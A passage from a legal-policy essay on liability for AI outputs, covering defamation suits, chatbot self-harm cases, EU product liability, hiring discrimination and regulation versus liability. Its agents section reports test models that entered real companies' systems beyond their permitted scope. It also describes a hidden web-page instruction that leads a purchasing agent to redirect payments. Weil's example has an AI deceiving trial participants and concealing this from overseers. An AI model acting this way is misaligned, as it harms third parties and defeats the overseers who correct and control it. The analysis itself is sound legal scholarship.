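Private records raise a similar problem. *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (Edwards, 2022) describes an artist who found photographs taken by her doctor in LAION's data. She had consented to their use only in her medical file. Models can also reproduce private information in their outputs. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports the recovery of 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, dozens of which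 contained names or contact details of private individuals. Removing a phone number before training respects the owner's privacy and guarantees that the model cannot recite it from that source, whereas an output filter has to recognise the number every time.

Copyright is an intermediate case. The courts in *Bartz* and *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* found that companies had infringed copyright by how they obtained or used works, even though users never saw those works. But keeping novels out of a model isn't necessary for safety, and money can usually compensate their owners.

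### Does the EU regulate the wrong end?

Eshaghi criticises the AI Act for assuming that controlling data will control a system's legal risks. He points to the German case over song lyrics, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, where the court had to rely entirely on national copyright law because the Act has no rules on who is liable for an infringing output. He proposes an annex on outputs that would allocate rights and responsibility along the chain of development. PYMNTS reports that Google argued more broadly in June 2026 that governments should regulate "outputs, not inputs" and rely on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it.

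Eshaghi is right that lawful data do not guarantee lawful outputs, and the experiments on insecure code and number lists support this well beyond copyright. But his example is weaker evidence against the Act than he suggests. The Munich court held OpenAI liable, so copyright law dealt with the outputs without the Act. A law on safety and documentation does not have to repeat rules that exist elsewhere.

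The Act also requires developers of the largest models to test what those models do, and the Omnibus added a ban defined largely by outputs. Under the amended Article 5, nobody may sell an AI system intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. A system with other purposes is also banned if its design, training or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers can clean the data, train the model to refuse, filter its outputs or take other measures, as long as the combination works. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

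This ban can apply before anyone has made an illegal image, whatever data the developer used. It seems better suited to the problem than a rule on data alone, because a model that has learned separately what children look like and what nudity looks like may be able to combine them, even if its data contained no abuse imagery.

The main reply to Eshaghi and Google is that some harms have to be stopped before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and if someone uses one to help build a biological weapon, a later judgment against the developer will not undo the deaths. For such a model, filtering the training data may be the only safeguard that still works when a hostile user has the model. Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, raised a different concern with PYMNTS, that only a few firms can train frontier models because they control the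 computing power, data and distribution. Judging outputs one at a time does not address that.

The reply does not justify every rule on training. Legislators can forbid a harmful output as soon as they can describe it, whereas Article 10 has had to wait for technical standards to be finished. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology, but they have no comparable test that an inspector could use to predict from a dataset whether a model trained on it will lie to its users.

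## How does liability for outputs work when the harm is not copying?

Most harmful outputs do not copy an earlier work, so nobody has to show where they came from. But claimants usually have to prove more than the output itself, and what else they must prove depends on the kind of harm. The table gives the general position in US law.

| Harm | What the claimant must show | Does the maker's state of mind matter? | When training evidence matters |
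|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false, damaging statement reached someone else, and the publisher was at fault | Yes, especially if the claimant is a public figure | To show how much care the maker took |
| Injury | A defective design or careless conduct caused the injury | No, unless the claimant wants punitive damages | To show that a safer design was possible |
| Discrimination | A discriminatory motive, or an unjustified difference in results | Only if the claim is about motive | To justify the system or propose a better one |
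| Acts of AI agents | Usually that a person or company acted intentionally or carelessly | Often | To show how much care the maker took |

### False statements by chatbots

A person who repeats someone else's libel is generally liable for it, so it makes little difference whether a chatbot's false accusation came from its training data or originated with the model. Fault is harder to prove. A private person usually has to prove that the publisher was negligent. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The evidence of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

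These tests assume that someone at the publisher considered the statement before it went out, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The company knows only that some answers will be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that one answer in ten million libels someone and a service gives a billion answers a day. The company can expect about 100 libels a day without knowing about any of them.

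In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered whether such general knowledge amounts to fault. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up and found out within 90 minutes that it had done so here. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Walters lost on three separate grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he admitted he had suffered no loss.

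On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would invent things. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified, without rebuttal, that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce such errors. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that a claimant who cannot show negligence cannot show actual malice either.

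The ruling is a poor guide to stronger cases because the only reader did not believe the statement and nobody lost anything. Goldman also sees a problem with judging developers by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard it must meet, while smaller firms may struggle to match it.

Other claimants have better evidence of harm. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) counted at least six American defamation cases over AI output by November 2025, including one that the solar contractor Wolf River Electric brought in Minnesota. The company alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely described it as a target of legal action. It puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and Futurism's *Pants on Fire* reports that some cancelled contracts were worth as much as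 $150,000. The Volokh Conspiracy also reported that a federal judge found Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it should need to prove only negligence.

Public figures have tried to establish fault by telling the company about the error before suing. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He then sued over 22 statements that Google's AI products made between 14 August and 17 October, most of them invented accusations of sexual abuse or other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. Existing law requires a claimant who sues an organisation to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, so she considered what people at Google knew rather than whether a chatbot can have a state of mind.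 They may have read the letters and done nothing. Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because nobody had warned OpenAI about the answer in that case.

Delaware courts dismiss a claim at this stage only if it could not possibly succeed, so the ruling does not mean that Starbuck's evidence is strong, and some of it is very weak. He relies on statements by Google's chatbot that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Chatbots do not normally have a record of what they told other users, and this one could have made up these statements, like the ones he is suing over. If he pursues the claim about deliberate bias, however, he will have to ask for evidence of how Google trained the system.

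Fault is easier to prove once a company has notice of a problem, because the question becomes what it did next. But blocking one false statement may not prevent the next. James Keene, a former FBI operative, complained to Google in May 2025 that AI Overviews had described him as serving a life sentence for murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint lists later statements, including one in June 2026 that he was serving life without parole and one in September that he was a former drug "kingpin". A court will have to decide whether his complaint about the first statement also gave Google notice of the later ones.

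Google's other defence is that users would not believe an AI Overview because of the disclaimers, an argument it made in an Illinois case, as reported in Law360's *Google* (2026). If courts accepted this generally, almost no AI output could be defamatory, even if it drove away many customers. The judge in Keene's case treated the disclaimer's presence as a disputed fact. Google may also have less protection for AI Overviews than for ordinary search results. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why Section 230, a US statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post, does not cover text that the company's own AI generates.

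A regional court in Munich avoided most of these difficulties in May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop making false statements that linked publishers to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law treats a search engine that only lists links as an indirect participant, liable once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is different because it composes new assertions that may appear in none of the linked pages. The court also rejected the argument that users must check the answers themselves. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

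The remedy explains part of the difference. German law requires fault for damages but not for an order to stop. The Munich order was also interim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on a similar case from Hamm. An order to stop helps someone who wants the falsehood removed, but it would not compensate Wolf River for lost contracts.

### Self-harm and dangerous advice

In injury cases, American claimants usually allege that the chatbot was a defective product. The first widely reported case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long use of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, his mother claimed that the service was defectively designed and dangerous, and the company replied that software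 is not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim.

The word "product" matters because American courts apply strict liability to defective products but generally require proof of negligence from people who provide services. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads the order as rejecting the argument that software can never be a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* considers the question still open. The order allowed the claims so far as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, because that part of the design is visible only in what the chatbot writes. The case settled before the court reached the merits.

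OpenAI now faces many similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to harm himself and gave him instructions. In February 2026, Judge Murphy combined this case with others before one California court (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The National Law Review counts twelve cases in the group. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without testing its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter and agree with users. More suits followed in October, including three announced by Tech Justice Law (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general filed on a single day.

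Another October suit resembles Case B, in which a chatbot's advice injures someone. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege she died because she reduced her seizure medicine on a schedule ChatGPT designed. They need to show that a defect in ChatGPT's design or a lack of care by OpenAI led to the advice, and that the advice caused her death, but they do not need to find a bad medical text in the training data.

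Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, usually compared with a safer, practical alternative. Neither test depends on what the designers knew or intended. California makes the risk-utility test easier for claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there has had to show only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule could matter as much as the definition of a product in the grouped ChatGPT cases, which are pending in California state courts.

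The National Law Review also describes a likely objection from developers, that the tests do not fit language models because no particular piece of programming produces a particular answer. But a claimant does not have to identify the faulty weight among billions, because an alternative design can be a different way of handling a conversation, such as ending it and giving the user a crisis line. Researchers can run the original and alternative designs on the same conversations and count the dangerous replies from each.

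Such a count would also help with causation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives dangerous replies in 100 of every 100,000 conversations with people in crisis, and that a safer design would have done so in only 10 of those 100. Without further details about a claimant's conversation, there is a 90% chance that the safer design would have prevented the dangerous reply. If the safer design would still have failed in 60 of the 100, the chance is 40%, and the claimant cannot show that it would probably have prevented the reply. A claimant who can show that must also show that the reply contributed to the death.

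Most claimants also sue for negligence, where the company's conduct matters directly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, alleges both strict liability and negligence for defective design and inadequate warnings. The allegation of rushed testing adds little to a strict liability claim over the design, since a badly tested product can still be safe, but it is central to negligence. A case can succeed on negligence alone. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes.

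### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or online, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

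Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer is not normally liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, unless the defect comes from software or updates under its control. It may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit this.

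The directive also deals with the problem that the company holds the evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
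- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume causation if the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of it. It must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure and the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

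If a death like the one in the epilepsy case happened in Europe, the parents might offer the chat records and medical evidence, and ask for the developer's tests of medical answers. If the developer refused a court order to produce them, the court would presume a defect and the developer would have to disprove it. The second presumption also links output-based liability to rules about training. Once the AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems apply, a breach could help an injured person prove a defect, if those requirements count as mandatory safety rules for this purpose.

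The parents would face one serious difficulty, because the directive's introductory text distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although it had printed health advice telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that its chatbot's advice is information of the same kind. The better answer seems to be that a chatbot differs from a newspaper because it generates the advice as part of its ordinary operation instead of carrying advice that a person wrote, but no court has yet applied the new directive to this question.

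The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not by itself cover discrimination or damage to reputation, and companies cannot claim under it, so it would not have helped Starbuck or Wolf River.

### Discrimination in hiring

US employment law contains a contrast much like the one between copyright and patent law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, so the claimant has to prove the employer's motive, often from indirect evidence. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has a worse effect on one group, and an employer can be liable for it without any discriminatory motive, just as an inventor can infringe a patent without having seen it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971),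 where a company required a high school diploma or test scores for jobs that did not need them.

Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rough test, the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a screening program selects 30% of men and 20% of women. The ratio is

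20% / 30% = 0.67,

which is below 0.8. The program would have to select at least 24% of the women to pass.

The ratio ignores the number of applicants. If 100 men and 100 women applied, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the program treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A program can also pass the test when the difference is far too large for chance, as with rates of 30% and 25% (a ratio of 0.83) and 5,000 applicants in each group. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, which matters more for AI tools because they can screen so many people.

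Even when a practice causes a disparity, the employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative that has less effect on the group and that the employer refused to adopt. Patent law has no such stage, since an infringer cannot avoid liability by showing that it needed the invention. In a disparity case about an AI tool, training matters again at this stage, because the employer may have to explain what data the tool learned from and whether its scores predict good work. The claimant may ask whether another version of the model would have predicted as well with a smaller disparity.

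Another difference is that a single song or libel can infringe a right, while showing a disparity requires the results for a whole pool of applicants, which a rejected applicant does not have.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how this works against a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because they had allegedly delegated the screening to it. In May 2025, without deciding whether the software discriminates, she allowed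 the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue.

While that case moved forward, the federal government retreated from the theory behind it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, moved to close pending charges that relied on the theory alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Private claimants like Mobley can still use the theory because Congress expressly wrote it into the employment statute in 1991, and that statute remains in force. But they must now gather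 the statistics with little help from the Commission, which used to investigate such claims.

If employers or developers adjust scores by race to remove a disparity, a court may also treat the adjustment as disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion test because its results were racially uneven. Searching for a fairer model before deployment is safer than changing the results afterwards, which is another reason a rule about results can affect how developers train.

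### Acts of AI agents

AI agents can cause harm without saying anything false or dangerous. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of outside companies. Anthropic reported that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

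Under an output-based rule, the breach would be easy to identify, since the model entered a system without permission. Most existing law requires more than unauthorised entry. The main US statute on computer intrusion applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a company that believes its model is confined to a simulation does not intend it to enter anyone's system. A negligence claim would depend on the company's precautions, such as how it set up the test and monitored the model. Even if the company was careless, negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

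An employer is liable when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. This rule is hard to apply to AI because it requires a wrong by the employee, and a model cannot be careless or malicious in the legal sense. Some decisions instead treat the AI system as part of the business. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

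Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think no rule that depends on tracing an act to a person can work for modern agents, because the system's choices and the user's instructions become too entangled to separate. They propose that businesses pay under strict liability or through no-fault schemes for particular industries. The test incidents do not need such a drastic remedy, since one company trained the model and ran or commissioned the test. The argument fits an agent in ordinary use better. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction to redirect payments on a supplier's web page, and a shop's purchasing agent reads the page and obeys. The developer could have trained the agent to ignore such instructions, the deployer could have required approval for new bank details, and the shop could have set a spending limit. A court could compare these precautions, as courts do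 after accidents with several causes, but doing so would be expensive relative to a small payment.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a common approach to these cases. They worry that companies could escape liability that depends on intention by using programs that have none. The law should therefore use objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do. It could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human is now liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the people who design and use the program would have to take reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of financial trustees, the company would have to meet that higher standard, so that nobody gets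 a lighter duty by replacing a human worker with a machine.

Responsibility always falls on people and companies, never on the program. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin treat a language model as a product that may be badly designed, rather than comparing it to a careless journalist. Each firm in the supply chain would owe a duty that fits its role. A developer would have to test for defamatory answers, filter them and keep the system up to date, and a warning to users would not excuse a bad design. Users would have to check an answer before publishing it. Under this approach, the public figure suing in *Walters* would not have had to prove actual malice, but he would still have lost because he had no evidence of negligence either.

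Replacing actual malice is the most doubtful part of the proposal. The rule protects human speakers from being frightened into silence, and Ayres and Balkin argue that a program cannot be frightened. But the company that would have to pay can be frightened, and it might respond by refusing to answer any questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin accept that the Constitution also protects people who want to receive information, but argue that this does not justify a subjective test. Since they also say that speakers and listeners generally get the same level of protection, it is not obvious why the actual malice rule should disappear. In *Starbuck*, Adams took a less disruptive approach and looked for knowledge among Google's employees.

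Another objection is that judging outputs can still require judging training. A standard of care applies to conduct, and a model's maker does much of its work before there is any output. Ayres and Balkin expressly include reasonable care in choosing the data for pretraining and fine-tuning. A claimant who starts with one false sentence may therefore end up asking for datasets, records of training decisions and internal emails, which brings back the expense and secrecy that an output-based rule was supposed to avoid.

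The objection is partly right, but a court can apply an objective standard mostly without examining how a model was trained. If one chatbot gives libelous answers to 1 in 10,000 questions about named individuals and comparable products do so for 1 in 100,000, a judge has some evidence of poor design without seeing any training data. The company may then want to introduce its training records to justify the difference. A claimant could also rely on what the company did after a complaint, as Starbuck and Keene do.

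The duty to choose data carefully deserves less weight than the duties to test and to respond. The experiments on insecure code and number lists showed that ordinary-looking data can make a model misbehave, so a court reviewing a dataset after an injury could easily blame the developer for a choice that nobody would have questioned beforehand. The court could more fairly ask whether the developer had tested the finished model for that kind of harm. The choice of data should count for more in some cases, such as when a developer trained a medical chatbot on a forum known for dangerous advice.

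## Which rule costs less once mistakes and developers' responses are counted?

To compare the rules, we need to count the mistaken verdicts each produces, estimate what those mistakes cost, and allow for developers changing their behaviour in response to each rule.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that AI services produce 1,000 songs that closely match earlier ones. The models derived 900 of them from the earlier songs, and the other 100 match by coincidence. All numbers in this example are invented. An output-based rule makes companies liable for all 1,000. If the law is meant to punish copying, 100 of those findings are mistakes.

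Suppose 900 of 1,000 songs are derived from the owners' work and 100 resemble it by coincidence. Under a rule that requires proof of copying, suppose the owners can prove it for 60% of the derived songs, and courts wrongly infer it for 20% of the coincidences. The courts then make 20 wrong findings and miss 360 copies. If a wrong finding does 10 units of harm and a miss does 1, this rule does less harm than one that judges only the output. If only 10 of the 1,000 songs are coincidences, the output rule does less harm.

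| Coincidences per 1,000 songs | Rule | Wrong findings | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Output-based | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | Proof of copying | 20 | 360 | 560 |
| 10 | Output-based | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | Proof of copying | 2 | 396 | 416 |

The totals leave out the cost of proving copying, such as experts' fees and searches of training data. With 100 coincidences, the rule that requires this proof saves 440 units over 1,000 cases before the cost of proof is counted, so the output-based rule is cheaper only if proof costs more than 0.44 units per case. With 10 coincidences, the output-based rule is cheaper even if proof is free.

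Which rule costs less depends on the share of matching songs that are coincidences. A coincidence costs 10 units under the output-based rule and an average of 2 under the training-based rule, a difference of 8. A derived song costs nothing under the output-based rule and an average of 0.4 under the training-based rule. One coincidence therefore offsets the savings from 20 derived songs. Ignoring the cost of proof, the output-based rule costs less only if fewer than about 1 in 21 matching songs are coincidences.

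The share of matches that are coincidences depends on how close a match has to be. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of the others. If the two kinds of passage were equally common, about 19% of the matches would be coincidences, far more than 1 in 21. For exact matches of 50 tokens, the share would be close to zero. An output-based rule therefore makes few mistakes about long verbatim passages. It would make more about short phrases, and probably about melodies, where the share is much harder to estimate.

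The result also depends on the assumption that a wrong finding is ten times as bad as a miss. Civil courts ordinarily ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. With equal weights and 100 coincidences, the output-based rule has a cost of 100 units and the other has a cost of 380. The output-based rule keeps the lower cost until a wrong finding is more than 4.5 times as bad as a miss. There is some reason to think it is that bad in copyright, since US courts can award far more than the owner lost, and fear of such awards may discourage people from releasing lawful songs.

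A wrong finding of infringement would do less harm if courts awarded less. In *Restructuring Copyright Infringement*, Bell and Parchomovsky (2020) object that copyright law treats unconscious borrowers much like pirates. George Harrison had to pay $1.6 million, although the judge accepted that he had not copied deliberately. Statutory damages, which owners can claim without proving a loss, are the exception. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work but can fall to $200 for an innocent infringer. Bell and Parchomovsky would grade every remedy by culpability in this way.

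| Type of infringement | Examples | What the owner could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | Unconscious copying, or taking only a song's general feel | Compensation for actual loss |
| Standard | A mistaken but arguable claim of fair use, or going slightly beyond a licence | Compensation, the infringer's profits and limited statutory damages, but usually no order to stop |
| Wilful | Repeated copying of whole works with no plausible excuse | Every remedy, including punitive damages and an order to stop |

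Their proposal keeps the requirement of copying, so someone who created a song independently would still owe nothing. But the same grading could make a rule that ignores copying more tolerable. If it cut the cost of a wrong finding from 10 units to 3, the output-based rule in the first example would cost 300 units and the proof-of-copying rule 420. A court would still have to find out how a song came about in order to choose the remedy, but the answer would affect only how much the company paid.

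### The same count for libel and injury

For defamation, it doesn't matter whether an output was derived from training data or matches it by coincidence. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations, 900 repeated from its training data and 100 invented. All 1,000 people suffer the same kind of injury, so holding the company liable for an invented accusation is not a mistake. A rule requiring proof of copying, with the same accuracy as before, would miss 440 of the accusations (360 repeated and 80 invented) without preventing any wrong findings.

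The mistakes that matter in defamation cases are about whether a statement was false and whether the company was careless. A developer that must pay for every false statement may also stop its chatbot from making true ones. The model does not count this loss, which may be large for statements about politicians and companies.

Courts are more likely to make mistakes about causation in cases about dangerous advice. Suppose 1,000 people are injured after following a chatbot's advice, and a safer design would have prevented 700 of the injuries. If the court presumes causation and the company cannot rebut the presumption, the company wrongly pays in 300 cases. If claimants have to prove causation, and courts are as accurate as in the song example, courts wrongly find causation in 60 cases and miss it in 280.

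Which rule is better again depends on how the costs of the two mistakes compare. If a miss and a wrong finding cost the same, the totals are close, at 300 and 340. If a miss costs twice as much, they are 300 and 620. If a wrong finding costs ten times as much as a miss, they are 3,000 and 880. That last ratio is harder to defend here than in copyright, because a miss leaves an injured person to pay for the harm and a dangerous product on sale, while a company can spread the cost of a wrong finding over all its customers.

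To reduce misses without abandoning fault, Ramakrishnan suggests in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a claimant point to an obvious malfunction instead of identifying the exact defect. He would also let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

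### Shavell's four considerations

The counts above assume that the victim sues and the company can pay. Shavell's four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and regulation before it also apply in the many cases where one or both assumptions fail.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge about risk than regulation does. A company generally knows more than an official about what its product does and what precautions would cost, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator knows only how risks are spread across an industry, and so must set one standard for every firm. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk, which makes safer firms spend too much on care and riskier firms too little.

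Liability gives firms too little incentive if they cannot pay or may escape being sued. In Shavell's model, a firm that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The term min(h, y) means whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller, because a firm cannot pay more than it has.

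The chatbot in an earlier example had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million injury, and a $3,000 filter would halve that chance. If every victim sues, the filter cuts the firm's expected costs from $10,000 to $8,000. If only half do, the firm expects to pay $5,000 without the filter and $5,500 with it, so the firm does not install the filter. The standard remedy, given by Shavell, is to divide the damages by the chance of suit. Here, courts would award $2 million for each $1 million injury.

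A second example shows how the two approaches can work together. Suppose two developers could cause harms of $25 million and $121 million, and a developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). The ideal spending is $4 million for the first developer and $10 million for the second. A regulator who knows only the average harm would require both to spend about $7.5 million. The table gives the combined cost of care and expected harm, in millions of dollars.

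| Approach | Half of victims sue | A fifth of victims sue |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 31.9 | 40.9 |
| One standard for both developers | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| Standard and liability together | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Ideal care | 30.0 | 30.0 |

When half of victims sue, the regulator does best to lower the standard to $4 million. The less risky developer meets it, and the riskier one spends about $6.8 million because it fears being sued. When only a fifth sue, liability is too weak to make either developer do more than a sensible standard requires, so the regulator returns the standard to $7.5 million. Shavell proves more generally that using both regulation and liability is best unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing or so strong that regulation adds nothing.

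Both regulation and liability have administrative costs. A regulator has to check firms that may never harm anyone, while courts become involved only after harm. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that legal costs and the parties' time come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. He concludes that liability mostly suits ordinary accidents, and that significant hazards to health or the environment justify direct regulation in addition to liability.

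### Harms too large to pay for

For the most severe AI harms, the clearest problem is developers' ability to pay. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, which involved no deaths, cost five times the $300 million figure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if an AI system killed a million people, any compensation award would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

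Limited assets can greatly weaken the incentive that liability gives a developer to prevent harm. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, and its developer has $50 billion in assets. Liability would cost the developer at most 0.2% of $50 billion, or $100 million, on average. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore be well worth it for society but not for the developer.

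Victims may also be unable to sue. If someone uses a downloaded model to help make a weapon, investigators may never learn which model it was, and a destructive enough event could leave no working courts. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspecting them costs little compared with the potential harm. Limited ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit and low administrative costs therefore all favour regulation before release.

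It is less clear whether developers or governments know more about the risks. Developers know their own models best, but governments may know more about which biological information is dangerous or which attackers are active. In Shavell's model, a required standard can also correct for firms underestimating a risk that only the regulator understands.

Weil, a law professor, thinks liability can still be the main way to govern AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three authors who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that revealed the risk of much larger ones.

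In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of compensation. The developer would therefore pay for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

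American courts would have to change the law to do this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the compensation, while here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the change, and that legislatures could also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to what their models can do. A developer would then have to satisfy an insurer before releasing a dangerous model.

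The calculation depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, each participant would have received $2 million instead of $20 million, and no experiment could show which figure was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, because a jury has at least seen one system fail. This is a good reply to people who think regulation avoids the problem, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable.

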